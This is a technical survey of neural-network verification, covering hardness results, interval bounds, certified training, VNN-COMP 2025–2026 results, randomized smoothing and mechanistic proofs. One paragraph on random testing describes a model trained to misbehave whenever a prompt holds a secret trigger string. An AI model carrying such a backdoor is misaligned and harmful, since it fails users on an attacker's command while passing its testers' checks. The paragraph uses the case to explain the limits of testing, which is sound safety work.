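The networks in these proofs are far too large to build. One bump in Wang and colleagues' version takes only 4m + 2 ReLU neurons for m inputs, or 3,138 for an image of 784 pixels. But the construction may need a bump for every block of cells in a grid, and even a coarse grid with ten steps per pixel has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a cleverer construction could be efficient. They considered the problem of estimating, to within δ, the minimum and maximum output of a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least ½, one can answer ½ for both without looking at the network. They proved that the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard for any smaller δ. Every network has an equivalent one with accurate interval bounds, but if a fast algorithm could construct it, a single interval pass over the new network would solve the estimation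 problem. So no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

Under a slightly stronger assumption, the new network must sometimes also be very large. A network U can take two groups of inputs, one describing a 3-SAT formula of some fixed length and the other giving truth values for its variables. Gadgets like those in the NP-hardness proof can make U's maximum over the truth values 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0 if it isn't. Fixing the inputs that describe a formula and letting the truth values range from 0 to 1 gives a box. If U had a version of polynomial size with accurate interval bounds, one interval pass over this box would show whether the formula is satisfiable, for any formula of that length. By a 1980 theorem of Karp and Lipton, the polynomial hierarchy would then have only two levels, which most theorists doubt.

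Developers don't face this problem in full, because they rarely need to reproduce a particular function. They can use any function that fits the data and that a small, easily certified network can compute.

### Three points that intervals can't separate

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, looked for classification tasks on which interval arithmetic cannot certify any network. Their example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The output should be positive for every input less than 1 away from 0, and negative for every input less than 1 away from −2 or 2, so only the points −1 and 1 separate the positive region from the negative ones.

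The network 1 − |x| does this correctly. But when it is written as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), interval arithmetic proves the middle label only up to a distance of ½. Another network does better:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(1 − 5·ReLU(−x − 0.9)) + 2·ReLU(1 − 5·ReLU(x − 0.9)) − 3.

If x is between −0.9 and 0.9, both inner neurons are inactive and interval arithmetic gives exactly f(x) = 1. On the boxes of radius 0.9 around −2 and 2, it gives exactly −1. On the larger box from −0.95 to 0.95, the true minimum is 0.5, but the interval bound is 0, so the proof fails.

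Replacing 0.9 by 0.99 and 5 by 50 extends the proof to a distance of 0.99. But Mirman and colleagues proved that no single ReLU network allows such a proof for every distance below 1. They showed that whenever a network gives the same output at two different inputs, the bounds that interval arithmetic computes for some box strictly between them include that output. Any continuous function that meets the requirement must be 0 at both −1 and 1, so the bounds for some box between these points include 0, and interval arithmetic can't prove that the output is positive there.

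With one hidden layer the limit is much stricter. Suppose the points 2, 4, 6 and so on have alternating labels, and each label must hold within a distance α of its point, where α is at most 1. Mirman and colleagues showed that no network with one hidden layer has interval proofs for 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up). For α = 0.5, nine points are too many. With two hidden layers, interval proofs are possible for any number of points when α is below 1, since each change of label needs only one steep, capped step like those in f.

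The paper presents its results as an explanation of why certified networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for this, because it depends on regions that almost touch, and four neurons are enough for 90% of the distance.

### No exact network for the maximum

Tighter relaxations can bound more functions exactly, but they have limits too. The triangle relaxation's bound on the maximum of two inputs was loose for the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no other ReLU network for the same function gets an exact bound on every box.

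The proof uses the fact that any network computing the maximum has finitely many neurons. Near some point on the line x₁ = x₂, every neuron therefore either keeps its state or switches exactly along that line. On a small enough box around that point, the proof can replace the whole network with the single-neuron version without loosening the triangle bounds. When the box is rescaled to the unit square, these bounds give an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. This failure is surprising because the maximum never falls when an input rises, so its largest value on a box is its value at the top corner.

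For functions of one input, the picture is better. The table shows whether every piecewise linear function of a given kind has a ReLU network with exact bounds on every interval:

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, same lower line for every neuron | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
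| Joint relaxation of a layer | yes | yes | yes |

These results don't contradict the 2019 theorem, which allows some error. For example, some ReLU network computes the maximum of two inputs to within 0.01, and its interval bounds are within 0.01 of the true bounds on every box. The impossibility proof rules out only an error of exactly 0. The three-point theorem also leaves no room for error, because it requires proofs right up to the place where the output must cross 0. The existence proofs use deeper networks, so the one-hidden-layer limit doesn't apply to them.

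If we already know a network's exact bounds on a single box, we can add neurons that make those bounds easy to compute, as in the construction by Mao and colleagues. One extra neuron is enough for the upper bound alone, even with interval arithmetic. For example, if m is the maximum of the two coordinates on the unit square, then 1 − ReLU(1 − m) equals m, and we can prove by interval arithmetic that it never exceeds 1.

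A developer can build a property into a network by capping an output in this way. For example, replacing the ACAS Xu score y for "clear of conflict" with 1,500 − ReLU(1,500 − y) guarantees that it never exceeds 1,500. But the original property covered only distant, slow intruders, while the cap applies to every input. ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the cap could lead it to issue "clear of conflict" when the pilot needs a warning. A cap also doesn't make an image classifier robust, because the correct class differs from image to image.

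### Training on the certified bound

In practice, developers try to make networks easier to certify by changing how they train them. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is small when the correct class's score has a clear lead over the others. With two classes and a lead of t, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵗ). To train for robustness, developers would like to calculate the loss from the smallest lead anywhere in the box around each training image, but computing that lead is as hard as verification.

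Adversarial training uses the lead at the worst input that an attack finds, so it may underestimate the worst loss. Certified training uses a certifier's lower bound on the lead, so it may overestimate it. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 on the original image and by 1 on the attacked one, while interval arithmetic proves only that the lead is at least −3:

| Training | Lead used | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
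| Ordinary | 2 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 0.31 |
| Certified | −3 | 3.05 |

Certified training changes the network's weights to improve the bound used to certify it. This can make a relaxation much tighter, as it did for digit classifiers trained this way in Salman and colleagues' experiments.

The best current methods combine the two kinds of training. CC-IBP takes a weighted average of the two leads. With a weight of 0.1 on the interval bound, the lead in the example is 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−3) = 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. SABR computes interval bounds on a smaller box that contains the attacked input. These losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst loss, so a low loss doesn't prove that the network is safe. The proof comes from a branch-and-bound verifier run after training.

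### Accuracy today

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), the CC-Dist method trains a network with CC-IBP and also trains it to imitate the internal features of a "teacher", an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The table gives the results, averaged over six training runs. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proves robustness within ten minutes. A change of 1/255 is one brightness level.

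| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Standard accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy | Teacher's standard accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 88.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 78.16% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 47.18% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 40.30% |

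On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the verifier certified nearly every image on which the attack failed. The main problem for these networks is now learning to classify robustly, rather than finding proofs. The teachers were much harder to certify. The teacher for this setting withstood the attack on 41.62% of the test images, but the verifier certified none of the 500 that De Palma gave it. For changes of up to 2/255, the figures were 73.26% and 1.2%.

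Progress has been slow at the larger perturbation size, 8/255. In 2019 Baader and colleagues cited 32.04% as the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this size, with a standard accuracy of 49.49%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) proposes training a student network to match its teacher's output scores instead of its features, and reports better certified accuracy than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

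### Why accuracy falls

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from robustness itself. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 95% accuracy, whereas De Palma's teacher network, adversarially trained against perturbations of up to 8/255, reaches 78%. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ. Making the network certifiable lowers accuracy by another 23 points, and researchers disagree about why.

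One explanation is that training on interval bounds restricts the weights too much. Interval arithmetic multiplies the width of each input's range by the absolute value of its weight, then adds the results. Suppose a neuron gives weights of 5 and −5 to two inputs that always rise and fall together by the same amount. Their effects cancel, but interval arithmetic computes a range for the neuron that is ten times as wide as each input's. Training therefore discourages large weights that cancel, although the network may need them to classify accurately.

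A tighter relaxation should avoid this, but Melis and colleagues note that training on tighter linear relaxations has consistently given worse results than training on intervals. They cite work by Jovanović and colleagues, who attribute this to optimization difficulties, because tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum z lies between −1 and just under 1, CROWN uses the lower line v ≥ 0. If the upper end rises to just over 1, CROWN switches to v ≥ z, and the lowest point of the line drops from 0 to −1. Training adjusts weights in small steps and works poorly when the loss jumps.

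If the optimization is the problem, better training should improve the results without a new architecture or certifier. De Palma's experiments partly support this. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding the teacher raised standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, so the earlier networks had not reached their architecture's limit. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point, but certified accuracy hardly changed.

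The other explanation is that limits of the relaxations, or of ReLU networks themselves, prevent any network of practical size from being both accurate and certifiable. Baader and colleagues see their 2023 result on the maximum function as a reason to train with joint relaxations or other more precise methods. But the result concerns exact bounds, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be certifiable.

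In networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit, layers can't increase the distance between two inputs, so half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up is a certified radius. These networks do better than ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that size.

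## How large are the networks that verifiers handle today?

In 2017, Reluplex took from seconds to days to answer each question about the ACAS Xu networks, which have only 300 neurons each, and some runs never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three verifiers each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. On the first 45 questions in the published list, all of them safe, the winning verifier took about 8 seconds each, including 6 seconds of start-up time. Better hardware explains part of the speedup, but a verifier called nnenum also settled all 186 without a graphics processor (GPU).

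### The 2025 results

VNN-COMP runs every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. An entrant can choose, for example, a machine with a 24 GB GPU or one with 64 processor cores and no GPU. Research groups propose the benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of related questions, and each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won in 2025. In the main track it settled 2,575 of 2,699 questions, or 95%. That figure is flattering, because 1,080 of the questions concern one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers. All but one of the 124 questions it left open come from three image benchmarks. The table shows its results on nine benchmarks from both tracks:

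| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 22 | 131 | 27 |
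| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet (photos) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| ViT (photos, transformer) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs (binary weights) | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG16 (photos) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 17 | 1 | 0 |

(The limits for TLLVerifyBench, CORA and VGG16 are averages for the same benchmarks in 2026, calculated from the totals that Ladner and colleagues give.)

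These percentages don't estimate how many images a verifier could certify in general. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, the proposers removed the questions that a simple bound already settles, so the remaining ones are harder than average. They also removed most ViT images for which an attack succeeds. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the benchmarks, including those three.

The VGG16 row needs even more care because its questions range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and the published totals don't break down the 17 proofs by size of change. A proof about changing one pixel lets only three inputs vary, one for each color, even though the network is very large.

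In 2026 the competition grew to 13 verifiers and 3,618 questions, and α,β-CROWN won again. Ninth place went to SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs an attack, computes bounds without case splits and then stops. Its developer entered it partly to find out which benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish good verifiers from simple ones.

### How α,β-CROWN works

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers now use similar methods. These verifiers pass linear bounds backwards through the network on a GPU, and use branch and bound where those bounds are too loose.

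The α in the name refers to the slope of each unstable neuron's lower line, v ≥ αz. CROWN picks this slope by a fixed rule, whereas α,β-CROWN adjusts it. In the example with two hidden layers and output y = v₃ − v₁, leaving α open for the neuron v₁ gives

y ≤ ¼ − ¼x − ½αx,

which is at most ½ + ½α for x between −1 and 1. Starting from α = ½, the bound is ¾, and lowering α to 0 improves it to ½. The verifier finds such improvements for all neurons at once by following the gradient, the same technique developers use to train networks. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop whenever it likes.

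The β deals with case splits. Suppose the linear bound is y ≤ 1 − x on [−1, 1], so y can be at most 2. Now split a neuron whose weighted sum is x, and take the case where it is active, so x ≥ 0. Adding a non-negative multiple of x to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid in this case:

y ≤ 1 − x + βx.

With β = 1 the bound is 1, the best possible for this case. β is a multiplier like those in Farkas' lemma, and the verifier adjusts it by gradient too, so it can handle each case with a series of matrix multiplications instead of solving a linear program. A GPU can process thousands of cases together. In one test on a digit classifier, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports 49,888 cases in ten rounds of splitting.

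Cutting planes then reduce the number of cases. For example, let a₃ be 1 if neuron 3 is active and 0 if it is inactive, and define a₈ the same way for neuron 8. If the verifier has shown that no counterexample has neuron 3 active and neuron 8 inactive, it can add the inequality a₃ ≤ a₈ everywhere else in the search. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, learns from failed cases in a similar way, using methods from SAT solvers. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team also added a step that discards the parts of a case that have already been proved safe. They say it cut the running time by more than half on a set of control problems.

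For small networks, α,β-CROWN can instead pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. α,β-CROWN settled every question about the TLLVerifyBench networks, the largest of which has 67 million parameters but only two inputs. It failed to settle 75 of 200 questions about transformers with 3,072 inputs and about a thousandth as many parameters. With two inputs, a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces, and most neurons are stable on each piece.

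The number of unstable neurons is a better guide, and one can raise it without changing what a network computes. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and outputs z. We can replace it by

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

which also equals z but uses two unstable neurons. The ReluSplitter benchmark consists of older competition questions together with versions rewritten in this spirit, so that the function and the property stay the same but fewer neurons are stable. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of its 220 questions in 2025, and nnenum settled only 24. Some of the older questions come from ACAS Xu, where nnenum had a perfect score, but others come from image classifiers, so the totals don't isolate the effect of the rewriting.

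The size of the input set matters too. In the MetaRoom benchmark, which tests whether a classifier recognizes indoor objects when a camera moves, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 questions for networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. But the movements are tiny, typically a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

The training method may matter most. Salman and colleagues tested digit classifiers with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The mixed-integer solver left about 18% of the test images undecided for an adversarially trained classifier, but none for a classifier trained for certification.

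Networks built from the NP-hardness proof are not always hard either. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, using gadgets like those in the reduction. The formulas have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, which gives at most 700 hidden neurons. Three verifiers settled all 100 questions. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 9 of the 50 safe networks safe. (Ordinary SAT solvers handle random formulas of this size easily, so the benchmark is mainly a test for bugs.)

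### Using more than one GPU

Bound propagation normally needs the weights and all the intermediate coefficients to fit on one GPU. The 2026 paper on parallelism tests two ways around this limit that developers already use to train large models. Its experiments use only two GPUs and measure memory rather than speed.

With tensor parallelism, each GPU stores and processes half of every large matrix. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, the method uses interval arithmetic for some neurons to avoid constant communication between the GPUs, which makes the bounds looser, and the effect grows quickly with depth. On a digit classifier from an earlier competition, with layers of 256 neurons, the bounds loosened by up to 6 units in the four-layer version and by almost 800 in the six-layer version. They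 were still valid, but bounds this loose are unlikely to prove anything useful.

The alternative is to split only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of the weights, fetches the rest of a layer when needed, and then deletes it. The bounds are exactly the same as on a single GPU, and peak memory fell by about a third on wide networks.

Splitting the weights among GPUs didn't help with branch and bound, because most of the memory went to the α slopes, which a verifier stores separately for each case it is processing. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 GB. For a CIFAR-100 network with 95 MB of weights, they took more than 4 GB, and splitting the weights slightly increased total memory use. The paper reports a proof for one property of that network, which the verifier found before splitting the problem into cases. It leaves dividing the slopes, or the cases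 themselves, among GPUs to future work.

Even if that works, a thousand GPUs would complete only about ten more levels of splitting than one GPU in the same time, if every split doubles the number of cases.

### Transformers and language models

The ViT benchmark is the competition's main test of transformers on images. The task is to prove that a network's classification of a small photo stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved this in 125 of the 200 cases within 100 seconds each, PyRAT in 83 and NeuralSAT in 67. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark's two networks so that verifiers could handle them. The networks have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and the team replaced layer normalization, a standard component of transformers, with a simpler component. Both networks classify only about 60% of unaltered photos correctly.

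The software still has trouble with small transformers. In the parallelism paper, running one of these two networks on two GPUs required fixing three errors in how the verifier handled array shapes. The run processed 78 cases in ten rounds, using about 1 GB of memory per GPU, but the paper doesn't report whether the property holds.

For language, the competition has safeNLP. One of its two classifiers decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions to chatbots. The pipeline has several steps:

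1. Take a sentence from the relevant class and generate variants that keep its meaning, by changing characters or words or by asking a language model for paraphrases.
2. Convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers with Sentence-BERT, a language model that represents sentences as vectors.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
4. Verify that a small classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class.

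The verifier analyzes only the final classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons and 4,226 weights and biases, and treats the language model as a fixed source of vectors. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions within 20 seconds each, and 647 of the boxes (60%) contained a counterexample.

Neither a counterexample nor a proof transfers directly to sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box, and Sentence-BERT may not convert any sentence into that point. A user might also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Kaulen and colleagues repeat the proposers' suggestion that verified classifiers could filter the inputs of larger language systems. The guarantee would then cover the filter's behavior on certain vectors, but not what the larger system writes.

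### The distance to a frontier model

Developers rarely publish the sizes of the most capable models. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as VGG16. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 810 GB, while the competition's larger GPU has 24 GB of memory.

A verifier that could store such a model would still have to check a much larger input set. Llama 3.1 represents each token by 16,384 numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens has over 16 million coordinates, compared with 3,072 in the ViT benchmark. A box that allows small changes to a single token has 16,384 free coordinates, which is closer to what verifiers attempt for images, but verifying that box would not cover a user who writes something else. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and an input can be about 128,000 tokens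 long, so the number of possible full-length inputs has more than 650,000 digits.

The properties differ too. Almost all the image benchmarks concern a small region around a known example. One benchmark, cersyve, covers an entire input space. It concerns safety certificates for control systems, such as those of robots, which have to hold in every state the system can be in within given limits. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs, and in 2025 only α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions. A claim that a language model never gives a certain kind of answer to any prompt is closer to this property than to robustness around one image.

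A language model also takes its own output as input, so a verifier would have to analyze 500 consecutive passes through the model to verify a 500-token answer. No VNN-COMP benchmark involves nearly that many passes.

### When verifiers are wrong

A wrong "safe" verdict is worse than "unknown", because it gives users false confidence. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong one. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it. This check can expose a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample.

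SoundnessBench tests for false proofs directly. Its designers hid a counterexample in each of its 50 questions, in places where standard attacks tend to miss it, so "safe" should never be the answer. α,β-CROWN reported a violation for all 50. NeuralSAT called 12 of them safe and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, called 18 safe. (Here too, the α,β-CROWN team designed the test.)

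The organizers had found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could break a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the 2025 results twice. One scoring required a counterexample to break the property exactly when they re-ran it, and the other allowed an error of 0.000001. The 30 false proofs earned full points under exact checking, but each received a 150-point penalty when the error was allowed. Across the main track, the number of penalties rose from 62 to 495, though α,β-CROWN had none under either scoring.

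The change was especially striking on CIFAR-100. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, answered "safe" to 190 of the 200 questions and came first under exact checking, but with the tolerance, 19 of those verdicts counted as wrong and it came last. One of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain those 19 verdicts. SobolBox, which mainly samples inputs and looks for extreme outputs, received 403 penalties on safeNLP with the tolerance. Its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as unsound.

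Rounding can also make an otherwise correct verifier prove something false. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic f(x) = x, so the maximum is 1. But the common 32-bit number format can't represent 16,777,217, and the sum rounds to 16,777,216 for every x in the interval. A verifier that computes its bounds in this format would conclude that f is always 0. A program that runs the network in the same format and the same order would indeed output 0, while one that uses 64-bit numbers could output 1. A proof can therefore be right for one implementation of a network and wrong for another.

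A verifier can keep its bounds valid by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In the example, the sum's upper bound becomes 16,777,218, and the verifier proves f(x) ≤ 2, which is true but loose. PyRAT's developers say it handles rounding soundly when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding this way keeps the proof valid for exact arithmetic, but covering a particular device would also require a model of how that device rounds.

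Under the stricter 2026 rules, the organizers re-run every counterexample in a fixed software version. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this reference run also rounds its arithmetic, so rounding can still decide borderline cases. The 2025 organizers named proofs for "safe" verdicts as a longer-term goal. Such proofs would be especially useful for verifiers like vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, which a Stony Brook University team built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

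## Which weaker guarantees avoid the hard problem?

Roughly speaking, weaker guarantees avoid the hardness by making claims about averages instead of about every input. A universal proof has to cover even inputs that nobody will ever send. Suppose a 3-SAT formula with 60 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment. The network built from it has exactly one counterexample among the 2⁶⁰ inputs made up of 0s and 1s, so drawing such inputs at random would hit it about once in 10¹⁸ tries. The claim "this network fails on fewer than one in a million of these inputs" is true whether the formula has one satisfying assignment or none, so we can support it without solving the formula.

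### Testing on random inputs

Suppose a tester draws N inputs independently from some distribution, and the network handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/N, since a higher rate would produce a failure in at least 95% of such tests.

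To show that the failure rate is at most one in a million, the tester needs three million runs without a failure. One million is too few, because a network that fails at exactly this rate has a 37% chance of passing a million tests. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same claim. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network, and the tester doesn't need the weights. But a service that answers a billion questions a day and fails on one in a million still fails a thousand times a day.

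The bound also assumes that inputs are random, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose somebody has trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so even if every test prompt contained a random one, three million tests would have only a 1 in 70,000 chance of including the right one. The person who chose the string can make the model fail every time, even though the tester's bound is still correct.

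Ordinary users can cause a similar problem if their inputs differ from the test inputs. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k·3/N. For k = 100, three million clean runs prove only that this rate is at most one in 10,000. The bound does not cover inputs that the test could never have drawn.

A test at 95% confidence can also give a wrong answer by chance. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, avoid this by computing bounds on the failure probability that hold with certainty. Their verifier uses branch and bound to split the input space into regions, and adds up the probabilities of the regions it has settled. On a set of ACAS Xu problems it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. But computing the probability exactly is #P-hard,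 and the method relies on the same bounding techniques as other verifiers, which give loose bounds on large networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with one that is easier to certify. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start from any classifier f. To classify an image x, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run f on the result, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f is most likely to choose for a noisy copy of x.

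Let p₁ be the probability of this class and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

of x, where distance means ordinary straight-line distance and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁). For σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a probability of 0.99 gives 1.16.

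The formula works because moving x a short way also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. In the worst case, f divides the space along a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. A move of length t then lowers p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − t/σ), which stays above ½ as long as t < R. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other f with the same starting p₁ produces a larger drop, so the guarantee holds for classifiers of any size or architecture.

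A narrow spike in f, like the one that fitted between the test points in the absolute-value example, has almost no effect on the average, so certification doesn't require finding such spikes. But f still has them, and the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy that classifier and run f many times for each prediction.

Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrong certificate. This took 110 seconds per image for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The table gives their results on 500 test images:

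| Radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

With a radius of 1, an attacker could change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise before passing the image to a standard classifier.

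The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 samples receive the same class, the 3/N rule, adjusted to 99.9% confidence, bounds the probability of any other class at 6.9/100,000. This gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million samples, even if f gave the same answer everywhere.

Predictions without a certificate are faster. A prediction using 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make it abstain more often by choosing images on which the vote is nearly tied.

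### Smoothing with many pixels

Most robustness benchmarks allow every pixel value to change by up to ε. If all d values change by ε, the image moves a Euclidean distance of ε√d. An ImageNet photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. When all values change equally, a certified radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of a brightness level per value. A radius of 3, at which certified accuracy is down to 12%, covers just under two levels.

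Changing the type of noise doesn't solve this. Blum and colleagues, among others, proved in 2020 that certifying a box of fixed size this way requires the noise in a typical pixel to grow roughly with √d, until it drowns out the image.

Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images can tolerate more noise. Suppose we enlarge a photo from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels. Averaging each 4 by 4 block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large without hiding more of the picture. The certified radius and √d both grow by the same factor, so the certified change per pixel stays the same.

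### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

A proof can also be about average performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs. The researchers then tried to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy, using proofs much shorter than one that runs the model on every input.

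The work began with mechanistic interpretability, working out from the weights what algorithm a network has learned. The models studied have a single attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copies what it attends to. If the input is 62, 62, 62 and 63, for example, the 63 gets about 53% of the attention, just enough to make 63 the output.

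This explanation reduces the number of cases. The head takes a weighted average, so a mixture of two smaller numbers can't distract it more than the worse of the two alone. For the input (7, 20, 63, 12), it is enough to check sequences that contain 63, the final 12 and either 7 or 20. A proof of this kind needs to consider only three different numbers at a time. Shorter proofs consider only two at a time and simplify the model further:

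| Proof | Accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Three numbers at a time | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Two numbers at a time | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first. The averaging trick in the third handles parts of the model that depend on the same number. Suppose one part contributes 10 if the largest number is even and 0 if it is odd, and another part does the opposite. The total is always 10, but adding up the two worst cases gives 0. Gross and colleagues move the average contribution of one part into the other before taking the worst cases, which gives the correct total of 10 in this example.

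Each of these bounds, unlike a test result, is a theorem about a particular trained model. But a bound of 95% accuracy allows failures on up to one input in 20, and the theorem doesn't identify them. To prove that the model is right on all 16,777,216 inputs, the bound would have to exceed 1 − 1/16,777,216. Proving a bound that tight is as hard as proving the model correct on every input, because it establishes the same thing. The short proofs avoid this difficulty by accepting looser bounds.

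The main obstacle to longer-range use is unexplained noise in the weights. If 10,000 small errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 100 times the size of one error. A proof that doesn't account for the cancellation has to allow for a total 10,000 times the size of one error. Gross and colleagues found that simplifying several weight matrices separately made the bound useless for this reason, even though each simplification was accurate.

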